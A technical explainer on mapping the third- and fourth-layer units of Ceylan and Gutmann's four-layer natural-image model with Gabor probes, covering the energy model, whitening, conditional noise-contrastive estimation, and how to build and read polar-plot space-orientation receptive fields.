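# Mapping the deeper units of image models with Gabor stimuli

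## Gabor patches, receptive fields and why deeper units are hard to read

A space-orientation receptive field is a map of how one unit in an image-processing neural network responds to small striped patches at many positions in its input. A unit is one output of a network layer, a number that the layer computes from the numbers below it. The patches are Gabor stimuli, sinusoidal stripe patterns that fade towards their edges. The experimenter varies their position, orientation and stripe width and records the unit's output each time. Michael Gutmann and Aapo Hyvärinen drew such maps in 2013 for a three-layer model of natural images, and *Conditional Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalised Models* (Ceylan and Gutmann, 2018) presents them for a four-layer network.

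Both the stimuli and the vocabulary come from research on the visual cortex, where physiologists had much the same difficulty. They could show an animal pictures and record a neuron's firing, but they could not directly see the connections that produced it.

### The Gabor function

A Gabor function is a cosine wave multiplied by a Gaussian bell. Up to notation, Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, and Loxley (2013), in *The two-dimensional Gabor function adapted to natural image statistics*, both write it as

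$$G(x,y)=A\,\exp\!\left[-\frac12\left(\frac{x'^2}{\sigma_x^2}+\frac{y'^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right)\right]\cos(2\pi f x'+\varphi)$$

$$x'=(x-x_0)\cos\theta+(y-y_0)\sin\theta,\qquad y'=-(x-x_0)\sin\theta+(y-y_0)\cos\theta$$

The value of $G$ at a pixel says how much lighter or darker than mid-grey that pixel is.

Eight numbers define a Gabor patch. The pair $(x_0,y_0)$ sets its position in the image, and $\theta$ sets its orientation. At $\theta=0$ brightness varies from left to right, so the stripes are vertical. The spatial frequency $f$ is the number of stripe cycles per unit of distance, and raising it makes the stripes thinner. The widths $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ set how far the patch extends across the stripes and along them. The number of visible stripes depends on both $\sigma_x$ and $f$. With a cycle of 8 pixels and $\sigma_x=4$ pixels, about two cycles are visible. If $\sigma_x$ is much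 smaller than a cycle, the stripes disappear and (at zero phase) a blob remains. $A$ is the contrast, and changing its sign swaps light and dark.

The last parameter, the phase $\varphi$, shifts the stripes while the envelope stays fixed. At $\varphi=0$ a light stripe sits in the centre and the patch is its own mirror image, so it is called an even Gabor. At $\varphi=90°$ the centre falls on the border between a light stripe and a dark one. Mirroring the patch then swaps light and dark, so it is called odd.

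The envelope limits how precisely a patch's frequency and orientation can be defined. A small patch contains few cycles, so it has no sharply defined frequency. Similarly, a Gabor filter must be long to respond to only a narrow range of orientations, as Hyvärinen, Hurri and Hoyer (2009) explain in *Natural Image Statistics*. This trade-off applies to every pattern, but Gabor functions achieve optimal joint localisation in space and spatial frequency, a property that Loxley says no other function shares.

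### The picture of a linear unit

The simplest unit multiplies each pixel of the image $I$ by a weight and adds up the results:

$$r=\sum_{x,y}W(x,y)\,I(x,y)$$

The unit has one weight for each pixel, so its weights form a grid of the same shape as the image. We can print them with positive weights light, negative weights dark and zero grey. This grid is all we need to calculate the unit's response to any image.

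For a linear unit, $W$ also shows what the unit responds to most. Among all images with the same total contrast (the same sum of squared pixel values), a scaled copy of $W$ produces the largest response. Vision science uses "receptive field" for both the part of the image that can change a response and the light pattern within that part that produces the largest response, because $W$ shows both when the unit is linear.

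Physiologists can't read a neuron's weights directly, so they estimate them. In reverse correlation, they show a long sequence of random images and average the ones that made the neuron fire. Ringach used a variant with sinusoidal gratings of many frequencies, orientations and phases to estimate the receptive fields of 70 macaque neurons, then fitted a Gabor function to each. The functions fit well, and their phases clustered near the even and odd cases, whereas earlier studies in cats had reported uniformly spread phases.

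### Simple cells, complex cells and the energy model

Ringach's neurons were simple cells, a category introduced by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel. Around 1960 they recorded from the primary visual cortex of cats (V1, the cortical area where most of the signal from the eyes first arrives) and found two types of neuron, simple and complex cells. According to *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1*, simple cells have distinct regions that prefer light and regions that prefer dark, and adding up the contributions of those regions predicts the response to new stimuli. Complex cells also respond strongly to edges and gratings of one preferred orientation, but they do so for a wide range of phases. When a grating drifts past, a simple cell's firing rises and falls as the stripes go by, while a complex cell's firing stays comparatively steady.

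The linear unit is a fair first model of a simple cell, but firing rates cannot go below zero, and they level off when the stimulus is strong. Hyvärinen and colleagues also describe a subtler departure. A simple cell responding to its preferred pattern fires less when a second pattern is added, even when that pattern's weighted sum for the cell is zero and the linear model therefore predicts no change. The usual explanation is contrast gain control, in which the combined responses of many neurons scale down the response of each.

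The linear model fails for complex cells. Swapping light and dark in the stimulus, so that $I$ becomes $-I$, changes a linear unit's response from $r$ to $-r$. But a typical complex cell responds about equally to a white bar and a black one, and no set of pixel weights can do that unless it gives zero for every stimulus.

The standard remedy is the energy model. It uses two Gabor filters that agree in everything except phase, one even and one odd, then squares their outputs and adds them:

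$$E=\Big(\sum_{x,y}W_{\text{even}}(x,y)\,I(x,y)\Big)^2+\Big(\sum_{x,y}W_{\text{odd}}(x,y)\,I(x,y)\Big)^2$$

In *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion*, Adelson and Bergen built motion detectors on this principle, with filters oriented in time as well as space. "Energy" here refers to squaring the filters' outputs.

A strip of nine pixels is enough to see it work. Let $x$ run from −4 to 4, let one stripe cycle take four pixels, and let the envelope have $\sigma=2$ pixels. To two decimals, the even filter has the weights 0.14, 0, −0.61, 0, 1, 0, −0.61, 0, 0.14, and the odd filter has 0, 0.32, 0, −0.88, 0, 0.88, 0, −0.32, 0. Now present a Gabor stimulus with the same envelope and frequency, and change only its phase:

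| Phase of stimulus | Even filter's output | Odd filter's output | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.77 | 0 | 3.14 |
| 30° | 1.53 | −0.88 | 3.14 |
| 60° | 0.89 | −1.53 | 3.13 |
| 90° | 0 | −1.77 | 3.13 |
| 180° | −1.77 | 0 | 3.14 |

Each filter's output varies between its full value and zero as the phase changes, while the sum of their squares varies by less than half a percent. This is because the outputs follow a cosine and a sine of the phase with almost equal amplitudes, and $\cos^2\varphi+\sin^2\varphi=1$. How close the amplitudes are depends on the width of the envelope. With $\sigma=1$ pixel and the same stripes, they differ enough that the sum falls from 1.07 at 0° to 0.54 at 90°. An energy unit therefore responds nearly the same at every phase only if its filters are wide enough to cover a reasonable stretch of the wave.

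Hyvärinen and colleagues caution that the formula describes a complex cell's response mathematically and leaves open how the brain produces it. They warn against reading it as a wiring diagram in which the complex cell collects the outputs of simple cells.

### Why networks trained on photographs learn Gabor-like filters

Gabor functions also appear in systems that contain no neurons, and the explanation starts with how modellers prepare their images. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sums of pixels along which a collection of image patches varies most. In natural images, the correlation between two pixels depends almost entirely on the distance between them, so the components are sinusoidal stripes that cover the whole patch, ordered from coarse to fine. These stripes have no location, which makes them poor models of simple cells, but PCA is still useful for preparing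 the data. Modellers drop the components with the least variance, which removes stripes too fine for the pixel grid. (At one cycle per two pixels, a grating can take only two distinguishable phases.) They then divide each remaining component by its standard deviation to get whitened data, in which every variable has variance one and no two variables correlate. These steps are all linear, so a filter learned on whitened data still amounts to one weight per pixel and can be displayed as an image. Whitening does not single out one set of filters, because whitened data stays white under any rotation.

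Independent component analysis (ICA) chooses the rotation by looking for outputs that are as statistically independent as possible. On natural images this is nearly the same as sparse coding, which looks for outputs that are usually close to zero and occasionally large. The central limit theorem connects the two, because a sum of independent quantities tends to be closer to a bell curve than its parts are. A filter that mixes several independent causes therefore has a less sparse output than one that isolates a single cause. A rough intuition for why the sparsest filters resemble Gabor functions is that much of a photograph is smooth, and its edges are local and oriented. A small striped filter gives almost no output on the smooth parts and a large output when a matching edge occasionally crosses it, whereas stripes that span the patch respond a little to most of what is in it. An experiment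 by Hyvärinen and colleagues gives better evidence. They took 50,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, whitened them, reduced them to 256 dimensions and maximised sparseness, without using a Gabor formula. Most of the resulting filters were confined to a small area, a narrow range of orientations and a band of frequencies.

It is less clear how well this explains the brain. Ringach compared the filters from ICA and sparse coding with the macaque data and found that the learned filters had more stripes than the real receptive fields. Both methods also missed a common type of neuron with a blob-like field and hardly any preference for orientation. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009) report in *Natural Image Coding in V1* that the underlying rationale is disputed too, with estimates of how much extra redundancy ICA removes, compared with PCA and related methods, ranging from insignificant to more than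 100%. These problems matter little for interpreting an artificial network, because its first layer reliably learns filters of this kind and anyone can look at them.

### Units without a picture

Above the first layer, a unit's weights can no longer be viewed directly as an image. In Ceylan and Gutmann's fully connected network, the second layer squares the first layer's outputs, adds them with non-negative pooling weights and takes a logarithm. This pooling combines several units into one output that tolerates the differences among them, as the energy model does with phase. A gain-control step then centres and rescales the outputs together, so the value passed on from each unit depends on all the others. A third-layer unit's weights can be printed, but they apply to second-layer outputs and have no positions on the pixel grid.

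Because the model squares its first-layer outputs, no single pixel pattern can sum up a deeper unit's behaviour. A patch and its negative produce first-layer outputs that differ only in sign. Squaring removes the difference, so every deeper unit responds identically to both patches. Complex cells pose the same problem, but here it affects every unit from the second layer up. Reverse correlation fails for the same reason. If the random images are as likely to appear as their negatives, each image cancels against its negative in the average, and the result is flat grey.

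The remaining options are to describe the unit's inputs or measure its responses. Hyvärinen and colleagues discuss the same choice for neurons, and write that modelling a neuron from its direct inputs is the more general approach. Vision researchers seldom take it, they say, because those inputs are technically very hard to find, and knowing them explains little about the neuron's function until someone knows what the inputs respond to. In an artificial network the inputs are easy to find, but the second problem remains. It is manageable for a second-layer unit, because the unit pools a handful of first-layer filters that can each be shown as a picture. For a third-layer unit, the description is a list of signed weights on pooled groups of filters, and few people could imagine the resulting pattern from it.

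Gabor stimuli are the obvious choice for measuring how units respond. They resemble the filters the first layer has learned, so a single stimulus strongly drives a small and fairly predictable set of first-layer units. They are compact, so the experimenter can tell where in the image a response comes from. They also have few parameters, each with a plain meaning, so the experimenter can change the orientation, for example, without changing anything else.

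The choice of Gabor stimuli is still an assumption. *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative* discusses Gabor functions alongside a rival description of early receptive fields, based on derivatives of a Gaussian. It also mentions physiologists who used a predictive model to generate stimuli tailored to the neuron under study. Training does not guarantee that a third-layer unit will respond most to a Gabor patch, or to anything close to one.

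## The four-layer image model that was probed

Ceylan and Gutmann built their network to demonstrate a method of statistical estimation. The network takes a small patch of a photograph and computes one number, which should be high when the patch looks like a piece of a natural image and low when it doesn't. It doesn't name objects or sort pictures into classes. The design extends the two- and three-layer models that Gutmann and Hyvärinen had already fitted to natural images.

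### The image patches

Ceylan and Gutmann cut patches of 32 by 32 pixels from 11 black-and-white photographs of wildlife scenes. They subtracted each patch's mean brightness, subtracted the average patch, and whitened the result. Of the 1,024 dimensions, they kept the 600 with the most variance, which account for 98% of the total variance. The lost 2% is mostly fine detail. *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2012) calls the same step in its two-layer model low-pass filtering for this reason. A Gabor stimulus with very thin stripes would therefore hardly reach the first layer.

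The patches are crops of larger photographs, so their centres do not differ systematically from their surroundings. This affects what the deeper layers can learn from them. *Learning a selectivity–invariance–selectivity feature extraction architecture for images* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2012) instead used complete scenes, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, for a three-layer model. Some third-layer units in that model responded most strongly to activity near the borders with none in the middle. Gutmann and Hyvärinen suggested that this might reflect how whole scenes are composed, with a centre that differs from its surroundings.

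### From the patch to the fourth layer

Before the first layer, a gain-control step centres and rescales the 600 numbers. With $\mathbf u$ for the list of numbers and $D$ for its length, the formula is

$$\tilde{\mathbf u}(\mathbf u)=\sqrt{D-1}\;\frac{\mathbf u-\langle\mathbf u\rangle}{\lVert\mathbf u-\langle\mathbf u\rangle\rVert},\qquad \langle\mathbf u\rangle=\frac1D\sum_{k=1}^{D}u_k$$

The output always has mean zero and variance one. Given (1, 2, 3, 6), the formula returns about (−0.93, −0.46, 0, 1.39), and it returns the same for (2, 4, 6, 12). The contrast of a patch, or of a Gabor probe, therefore has essentially no effect on the layers above. This is meant to cancel some effects of lighting. A branch photographed at noon and at dusk gives very different pixel values, but the rescaled values depend more on the branch than on the light.

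The first layer extracts features. Each of its 600 units takes a signed weighted sum of the rescaled inputs:

$$z^{(1)}_j=\mathbf w^{(1)}_j\cdot\tilde{\mathbf u}$$

The second layer pools their squares. Each of its 200 units has its own pooling weights $\mathbf q_j$, and its output is

$$z^{(2)}_j=\log\!\left(\mathbf q^{(2)}_j\cdot\big(\mathbf z^{(1)}\big)^2+1\right)$$

Ceylan and Gutmann keep the pooling weights nonnegative by learning an unrestricted number for each connection and using its square as the weight. Squaring the outputs builds in the assumption that photographs and their negatives have the same regularities. The logarithm then compresses large values, so the unit's output roughly follows its largest input. Adding 1 keeps the output at zero when every input is zero.

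A second round of gain control then whitens the 200 outputs, reduces them to 196 dimensions and rescales them. The four dimensions were probably dropped because some units duplicated others. In the three-layer model, Gutmann and Hyvärinen went from 50 dimensions to 46 at the same point because some second-layer units were copies of each other, and the variance in the last few dimensions fell abruptly from about $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-7}$.

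The centring has a larger effect than the reduction. A two-layer model of this kind scores a patch by the total activity of its second layer, so the score doesn't depend on which units are active together. Gutmann and Hyvärinen subtracted the average activity before adding a third layer, so the third layer received only the differences between units. The 2018 network follows the same procedure.

Its third layer has 60 units that again take signed weighted sums, and its fourth has 30 units that pool the third:

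$$z^{(3)}_j=\mathbf w^{(3)}_j\cdot\tilde{\mathbf u}^{(3)},\qquad z^{(4)}_j=\mathbf q^{(4)}_j\cdot\mathbf z^{(3)}$$

Here $\tilde{\mathbf u}^{(3)}$ is the list of 196 numbers. Like the second layer, the fourth layer has non-negative weights, but it uses no squares or logarithm. Suppose a pooling unit receives the inputs 3 and −4, each with a weight of 1. Under the second-layer rule, its output is $\log 26$, or about 3.26, and flipping the sign of either input doesn't change it. Under the fourth-layer rule, its output is −1. A fourth-layer unit therefore gives its largest outputs when the third-layer units it pools are strongly positive together.

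There is no nonlinearity between the third layer and the fourth, so a fourth-layer unit is also a signed weighted sum of the 196 inputs to layer three. It differs from a third-layer unit only in how it gets its weights. It can add the 60 third-layer units together but never subtract one, and its response to any stimulus is exactly the weighted sum of their responses.

| Stage | Numbers in | Numbers out | Operation |
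|---|---|---|---|
| Gain control | 600 | 600 | Centre and rescale |
| Layer 1 | 600 | 600 | Signed weighted sums |
| Layer 2 | 600 | 200 | Non-negative sums of squares, then logarithm |
| Gain control | 200 | 196 | Whiten, drop four dimensions, rescale |
| Layer 3 | 196 | 60 | Signed weighted sums |
| Layer 4 | 60 | 30 | Non-negative weighted sums |

The four layers have 493,560 weights between them, of which 360,000 belong to the first.

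### Full connections and learned pooling

The network is fully connected, so every unit has its own weight for each input from the stage below. A convolutional network instead applies one small set of weights at every position, so a pattern that moves across the image produces the same response in a new place. Ceylan and Gutmann deliberately left out this translation invariance. If one of their units responds to a vertical edge at the top left, another will respond to the same edge at the bottom right only if training produced that response separately.

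The inputs don't suit convolution. Each of the 600 whitened numbers measures a pattern that spans the whole patch, so neighbouring entries in the list don't correspond to neighbouring places. The network even had to learn to restrict each first-layer filter to a small area.

Pooling is learned too. In many image networks the designer fixes the pooling rule, for example by having each pooling unit take the largest value in a small neighbourhood. Here each second-layer unit can draw on any of the 600 first-layer units, whatever their position, orientation or spatial frequency, and the architecture doesn't require it to pool similar filters.

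### Activity as probability

The network becomes a statistical model of images once its activity counts as a log-probability. With $L$ layers in place and $K$ units in the top one, the score of a patch is

$$\log\tilde\phi=\sum_{j=1}^{K} f_{\rm th}\big(z^{(L)}_j+b_j\big),\qquad f_{\rm th}(u)=0.25\log\cosh(2u)+0.5u+0.17$$

The function $f_{\rm th}$ is a smooth version of $\max(0,u)$. It is close to zero when $u$ is well below zero, 0.17 at zero, and close to $u$ when $u$ is large. The numbers $b_j$ are learned too, and they act as thresholds. If $b_j=-2$, unit $j$ adds little to the score until its output passes 2. A patch that strongly activates many top-layer units gets a high score, which means it is likely under the model.

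The full model also has a Gaussian term, $-\tfrac12\mathbf u\cdot\mathbf u$, which accounts for the variances and correlations of the inputs. Ceylan and Gutmann were interested in the structure this term misses, so they gave the noise used in training a matching term. The two terms cancel, leaving only $\tilde\phi$ to learn.

The scores aren't yet log-probabilities, because $\phi$, the exponential of the full score, doesn't integrate to one over all possible patches, as a probability density must. Dividing $\phi$ by its integral $Z$ would fix that, but the integral runs over 600 dimensions, and even a coarse grid of ten points per dimension would need $10^{600}$ evaluations. Statisticians call such a model unnormalised and call $Z$ its partition function. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a model, chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. It needs $Z$, because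 without it the fit could raise the photographs' scores forever by raising the score of every patch.

### Telling photographs from noise

Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, avoid the integral by turning the problem into classification. They mix the data with artificial noise from a known distribution $p_n$ and train the model to tell the two apart. With $\nu$ noise samples for every data sample, a model density $p_m$ gives the probability that a sample $\mathbf u$ is real data as

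$$P(\text{data}\mid\mathbf u)=\frac{p_m(\mathbf u)}{p_m(\mathbf u)+\nu\,p_n(\mathbf u)}$$

With enough data, the best classifier of this form has $p_m$ equal to the true density of the data. Raising every score no longer helps, because the classifier would then mistake noise for data. Training learns the normalising constant along with the other parameters, as a number added to the log-score, so no integral is needed.

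The difficulty is choosing the noise. For their two-layer image model, Gutmann and Hyvärinen drew the noise uniformly from the sphere on which all gain-controlled patches lie, with ten noise samples per patch. But if noise and data differ too much, the classifier can separate them without capturing much of the structure of photographs. This remains a limitation, and *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes the method as heavily dependent on the noise distribution.

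Ceylan and Gutmann's conditional version makes the noise out of the data. Each patch $\mathbf x$ gets $\kappa$ noisy copies $\mathbf y=\mathbf x+\varepsilon\boldsymbol\xi$, where $\boldsymbol\xi$ is Gaussian noise, independent in every dimension, and $\varepsilon$ sets its strength. The classifier receives a patch and one of its copies in random order and has to identify the original. The probability that the first of the pair, $\mathbf u_1$, is the original is

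$$\frac{\phi(\mathbf u_1)/Z}{\phi(\mathbf u_1)/Z+\phi(\mathbf u_2)/Z}=\frac{\phi(\mathbf u_1)}{\phi(\mathbf u_1)+\phi(\mathbf u_2)}$$

The same $Z$ divides every term, so it cancels and doesn't need to be computed or learned. The noise distribution also cancels because it is symmetric, meaning a step from $\mathbf x$ to $\mathbf y$ is as likely as the reverse. The drawback is that, with $Z$ unknown, the model can give how many times likelier one patch is than another but not the probability density of either, though this doesn't matter for learning features.

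Over $N$ patches, with the Gaussian terms cancelled, training minimises the loss

$$J=\frac{2}{\kappa N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{\kappa}\log\!\big[1+e^{-G_{ij}}\big],\qquad G_{ij}=\log\tilde\phi(\mathbf x_i)-\log\tilde\phi(\mathbf y_{ij})$$

$G$ is the original's score minus the copy's. At $G=0$ the classifier gives each a probability of 50%, and the pair contributes $2\log2\approx1.39$ to the average. At $G=2$ it gives the original a probability of 88%, and the contribution falls to 0.25. At $G=-2$ it gives the copy a probability of 88%, and the contribution rises to 4.25.

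### How strong the noise should be

With no noise, the two members of a pair are identical and the loss is $2\log2$ for any weights, so the weights cannot be learned. Ceylan and Gutmann start from a small $\varepsilon$ and increase it until the loss is far enough from $2\log2$. The example patches they print have $\varepsilon=0.75$, which is strong noise because the whitened data have a standard deviation of one in each dimension.

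Noise can also be too strong. Omer and Michaeli (2020), in *Contrastive Divergence Learning is a Time Reversal Adversarial Game*, show that each training step raises the scores of originals and lowers those of copies, weighting each pair by the probability the classifier gives to the wrong answer. When strong noise makes every pair easy to classify, these weights are all close to zero and learning practically stops. They point out that a classifier could reach this point with photographs by checking which image is smoother. When the noise is weak, the copies stay so close to the data that the model misses the large-scale shape of the distribution.

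Whitening makes the smoothness shortcut much less useful in the 2018 model. When noise with equal variance in every whitened dimension is converted back to pixels, it has the same correlations between pixels as the photographs (apart from the detail lost in the reduction to 600 dimensions), so it looks cloudy rather than grainy. The copies differ from the originals in overall variance, but gain control removes differences of scale. To do well, the network has to use structure that pairwise correlations don't capture.

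In Ceylan and Gutmann's own tests, which method was more accurate depended on the data. On artificial data lying close to a ring-shaped surface in five dimensions, the conditional method's error was about a tenth of that of the original method, most of whose noise fell inside the ring. On simple Gaussian data, the original method was more accurate. For the image model, both methods learned similar first-layer filters, the conditional version perhaps slightly faster.

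Ceylan and Gutmann showed that for very small $\varepsilon$ the loss approaches that of score matching, another method for unnormalised models. But *A Unified View on Learning Unnormalized Distributions via Noise-Contrastive Estimation* (Ryu, Shah and Wornell, 2024) found that the estimates themselves do not converge in this way, and that their variance grows without bound unless there are enough noisy copies per data point. The image model used noise far from the small-$\varepsilon$ limit, so this correction matters little for its features.

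### One layer at a time

Ceylan and Gutmann began by training the first layer alone, as a complete model. Its 600 outputs passed through $\log(z^2+1)$ and then the thresholds, and the sum of the results was the score. They then froze the first-layer weights, added the second layer, and trained it with the score now coming from its 200 units. They added and trained the third and fourth layers in the same way.

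In most deep networks, training adjusts all layers together, so the early layers adapt to the later ones. In the 2018 network, each layer was trained and then frozen before the next was added, so the first-layer filters are those that best separate photographs from noise on their own. For their two-layer model of 2012, Gutmann and Hyvärinen started with filters from a one-layer model but then trained both layers together. Freezing probably reduces accuracy somewhat, but it gives each layer a purpose of its own. A third-layer unit in the 2018 network had to help tell photographs from noise before the fourth layer existed, so it is more than an intermediate step towards that layer.

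### What the objective rewards

The loss falls when top-layer units exceed their thresholds for photographs and stay below them for noise. According to Gutmann and Hyvärinen, this happens when the first-layer weights match features specific to natural images and the pooling weights match regularities in how those features occur together.

An example with four first-layer units shows why sparse features do well. Suppose a photograph gives the outputs 4, 0, 0, 0 and its noisy copy gives 2, 2, 2, 2. The squares add up to 16 in both cases. After $\log(z^2+1)$, the photograph's values are 2.83, 0, 0, 0 and the copy's are 1.61, 1.61, 1.61, 1.61, so the copy has the higher sum, 6.44 to 2.83. But if only the excess of each value over a sharp threshold of 2 counts, the photograph scores 0.83 and the copy scores 0. Training therefore leads to filters that concentrate a photograph's activity in a few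 units, much as ICA and sparse coding do.

The modellers chose the shape of $f_{\rm th}$, and it may not be the best one. In the two-layer model, photographs produced more large pooled outputs than noise did, but also more outputs near zero, and a threshold makes no use of the second difference. Gutmann and Hyvärinen therefore tried a version that also learned the function's shape during training. The learned curve was high for both small and large outputs and dipped in between. The features were much the same as with the threshold, although some second-layer units pooled filters from more scattered positions and 66 of the 160 had negligible weights. This is some evidence that the thresholds don't determine what the units detect, but the comparison covered only two layers.

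The network is trained without labels, and nothing in its loss refers to edges, corners or objects. If a unit responds to something a person can name, it is because that pattern helps to tell photographs from noise. Such patterns need not be parts of objects. Gutmann and Hyvärinen reported that the third-layer features of their model were not, even though they had trained it on complete scenes. They thought that more features might change this, and that more layers might also be necessary. The 2018 network has the extra layer, but its third layer has only 60 units, compared with 100 in the larger version of the earlier model.

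## From Gabor probes to a polar-plot receptive field

To map the responses of each of the 60 third-layer units, Ceylan and Gutmann probed the trained network with Gabor stimuli at different locations, orientations and frequencies, and drew the responses as polar plots. They describe the method briefly and refer to *A three-layer model of natural image statistics* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2013).

The 2018 paper does not give the orientations, frequencies or phases of the Gabor probes, or the number or spacing of their locations. It also does not explain how responses are scaled to fit the plots or how negative responses appear. The instructions for its code, *CNCE matlab*, name the function that draws the maps but list none of these settings. Hyvärinen's *Publications by topic* links to Matlab code for the 2013 model, which is the natural place to look for the original settings. Anyone working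 from the 2018 description alone has to choose these settings again, and several of them change what a map appears to show.

### The procedure

1. Choose a set of locations in the 32 by 32 patch, a set of orientations covering 180°, a few spatial frequencies, and one or more phases.
2. For each combination, draw the Gabor stimulus on a 32 by 32 grid of pixels.
3. Prepare it as if it were a photograph: subtract its mean brightness, subtract the average training patch, and apply the whitening transformation that leaves 600 numbers.
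4. Run those numbers through the trained network.
5. Record the output of every third-layer unit.
6. If there are several phases, combine their responses into one number, for example by keeping the largest.
7. For each unit, draw a polar plot of the responses at each location.

The whitening transformation in step 3 has to be the one computed from the photographs. One computed from the probes would give a different set of 600 coordinates, so the first-layer weights would multiply the wrong quantities. The code computes the matrices when it prepares the training data and stores them for later use.

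The weights stay fixed throughout and the network has no randomness, so one presentation of each probe is enough. A physiologist has to average over repeated presentations because a neuron's firing varies.

Someone who retrains the network from the published code will not get the same 60 units. The 11 photographs used in the paper can't be downloaded separately, so the code fetches 11 random images from the same collection. The new units may well be similar in kind, but unit 19 in one network doesn't correspond in any particular way to unit 19 in another.

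### How to read the plots

Ceylan and Gutmann state that each polar plot is centred on the probed location and that its largest radius indicates the size of the Gabor envelope, and therefore the spatial frequency. Larger circles mean lower frequencies. They don't explicitly say what the angle and the distance from the centre represent, but the natural reading is that the angle gives the orientation and the distance gives the strength of the response.

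In symbols, let $r(\mathbf p,\alpha,f)$ be a unit's response to a stimulus at location $\mathbf p$ with stripes running in direction $\alpha$ and frequency $f$. The curve around $\mathbf p$ then has the radius

$$\rho(\alpha)=\rho_{\max}(f)\,\frac{r(\mathbf p,\alpha,f)}{r_{\max}}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest response and $\rho_{\max}(f)$ is the radius that stands for the envelope. Stripes running at 10° are the same as stripes running at 190°, so each response belongs at two opposite points on the curve. A location where the unit prefers vertical stripes gives a tall, narrow figure, while a location where it responds equally to all orientations gives a circle. (The angle $\theta$ in the Gabor formula points across the stripes, so a plot whose lobes lie along them has to add 90°.)

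The link between circle size and frequency works only if the envelope grows with the stripe width. A stimulus with stripes twice as wide then covers twice the distance in each direction and contains the same number of cycles. This scaling resembles that of the first-layer filters, but size and frequency change together. A unit that responds most in the large circles might therefore prefer coarse stripes or stimuli that cover more of the patch. Distinguishing these would require more probes with the frequency fixed and the envelope varied.

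Readers who know the older physiology literature can easily misread these maps. Russell De Valois and colleagues also used polar plots in which the angle showed orientation, but distance from the centre showed spatial frequency, as Webster and De Valois (1985) explain in *Relationship between spatial-frequency and orientation tuning of striate-cortex cells*. They marked the orientations and frequencies at which a neuron's response fell to half its maximum, and used these four points as the extremes of an ellipse. Each plot described a whole neuron and gave no locations. A mark near the centre meant that the neuron preferred coarse stripes. In a space-orientation receptive field, a point near the centre means a weak response, and coarse stripes produce the largest circles.

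### Choosing the grid

Finding a unit's best frequency first and then varying orientation only at that frequency would take fewer measurements. Webster and De Valois tested whether this shortcut is reliable for neurons in the visual cortex of cats. They obtained complete data from 24 neurons, using many combinations of orientation and frequency. In almost all of them, the preferred orientation hardly depended on frequency. But in most, the preferred frequency fell as the orientation moved away from the best one. In the most extreme neuron, a turn of 15° halved the preferred frequency.

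They also describe a theoretical case, due to John Daugman, in which separate sweeps fail completely. A receptive field with an elongated centre and surround can give the same maximum response at every orientation if the frequency is right for each. Sweeping orientation at one frequency, and frequency at one orientation, would suggest a single preferred stimulus that does not exist. Testing a full grid of orientations and frequencies avoids this error.

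The size of the orientation steps limits how well a map can show curvature. In *Local sensitivity to stimulus orientation and spatial frequency*, Tao, Zhang, Smith and colleagues mapped small regions within the receptive fields of macaque neurons in V2, the visual area after V1. In about 20% of the neurons, neighbouring regions differed by more than 25° in preferred orientation. A grid with 45° steps could assign both regions the same orientation and make a bend of that size look straight, while 15° steps would usually reveal it.

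The spacing of the locations should depend on the size of the stimulus. Two Gaussian envelopes of width $\sigma$ with centres a distance $d$ apart overlap by $\exp(-d^2/4\sigma^2)$, where 1 means they coincide. With locations 4 pixels apart, neighbouring envelopes of $\sigma=4$ pixels overlap by 0.78, and those of $\sigma=2$ pixels by 0.37. At $\sigma=1$ pixel the overlap is only 0.02, so a small filter between two grid points could go undetected.

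A reasonable grid for a 32 by 32 patch might have 8 by 8 locations, 12 orientations, 4 frequencies and 4 phases. The number of forward passes is

$$64\times12\times4\times4=12{,}288.$$

This number does not depend on how many units we map, because each pass computes every unit's output. One pass takes about 1.15 million multiplications: 614,400 for the first whitening step, 39,200 for the second and 493,560 for the four layers. The whole grid needs about 14 billion, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds if it handles many probes at once. Even a dense grid, with every pixel as a location, 36 orientations, 10 frequencies and 4 phases, has 1,474,560 probes and needs about 1.7 trillion multiplications. For comparison, training the full model took one to two days on a CPU, according to *CNCE matlab*.

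According to the same instructions, drawing the maps for layers three and four can be slow. The number of plots is probably a bigger reason than the network's arithmetic, since 60 units at 64 locations need 3,840 polar plots for each frequency. A program that runs the probes one by one for each unit would also repeat most of the work.

Physiologists have to test far fewer stimuli. Webster and De Valois used 10 spatial frequencies, in steps of half an octave, and orientations in steps of 15° or 5°. Each grating typically drifted for 20 cycles at two cycles per second, so each combination took 10 seconds. A full set took more than an hour, and they did not complete it for many neurons. They also tested only one stimulus position for each neuron, whereas the map of an artificial unit covers dozens.

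### Contrast, polarity and the missing blank

Gain control cancels contrast, so the grid does not need to vary it. An extremely faint probe is an exception, because the average training patch is subtracted before gain control and could make up most of the result.

Squaring also removes the difference between a probe and its negative, so maps of deeper units don't show whether a contour is light on dark or dark on light. Only phases from 0° to 180° need testing, because a probe with a phase of 200° is the negative of one with a phase of 20°.

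The rescaling also removes a control that physiologists rely on. Webster and De Valois included a blank trial to measure each neuron's firing without a grating. In the image network, subtracting the averages turns a blank patch into all zeros, so gain control would have to divide zero by zero. If subtracting the average training patch left a small remainder, the network would scale it up to full size and respond to that.

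A baseline matters because a third-layer unit's response may not be zero when a probe misses its receptive field. Such a probe leaves many second-layer units silent. The second gain-control step expresses their activity relative to its usual level, so a silent unit can have a negative value at the input to layer three. If the third-layer weight on that unit is also negative, the response rises. The typical response over all locations and orientations can substitute for the blank, and subtracting it before plotting would make weak local preferences easier to see.

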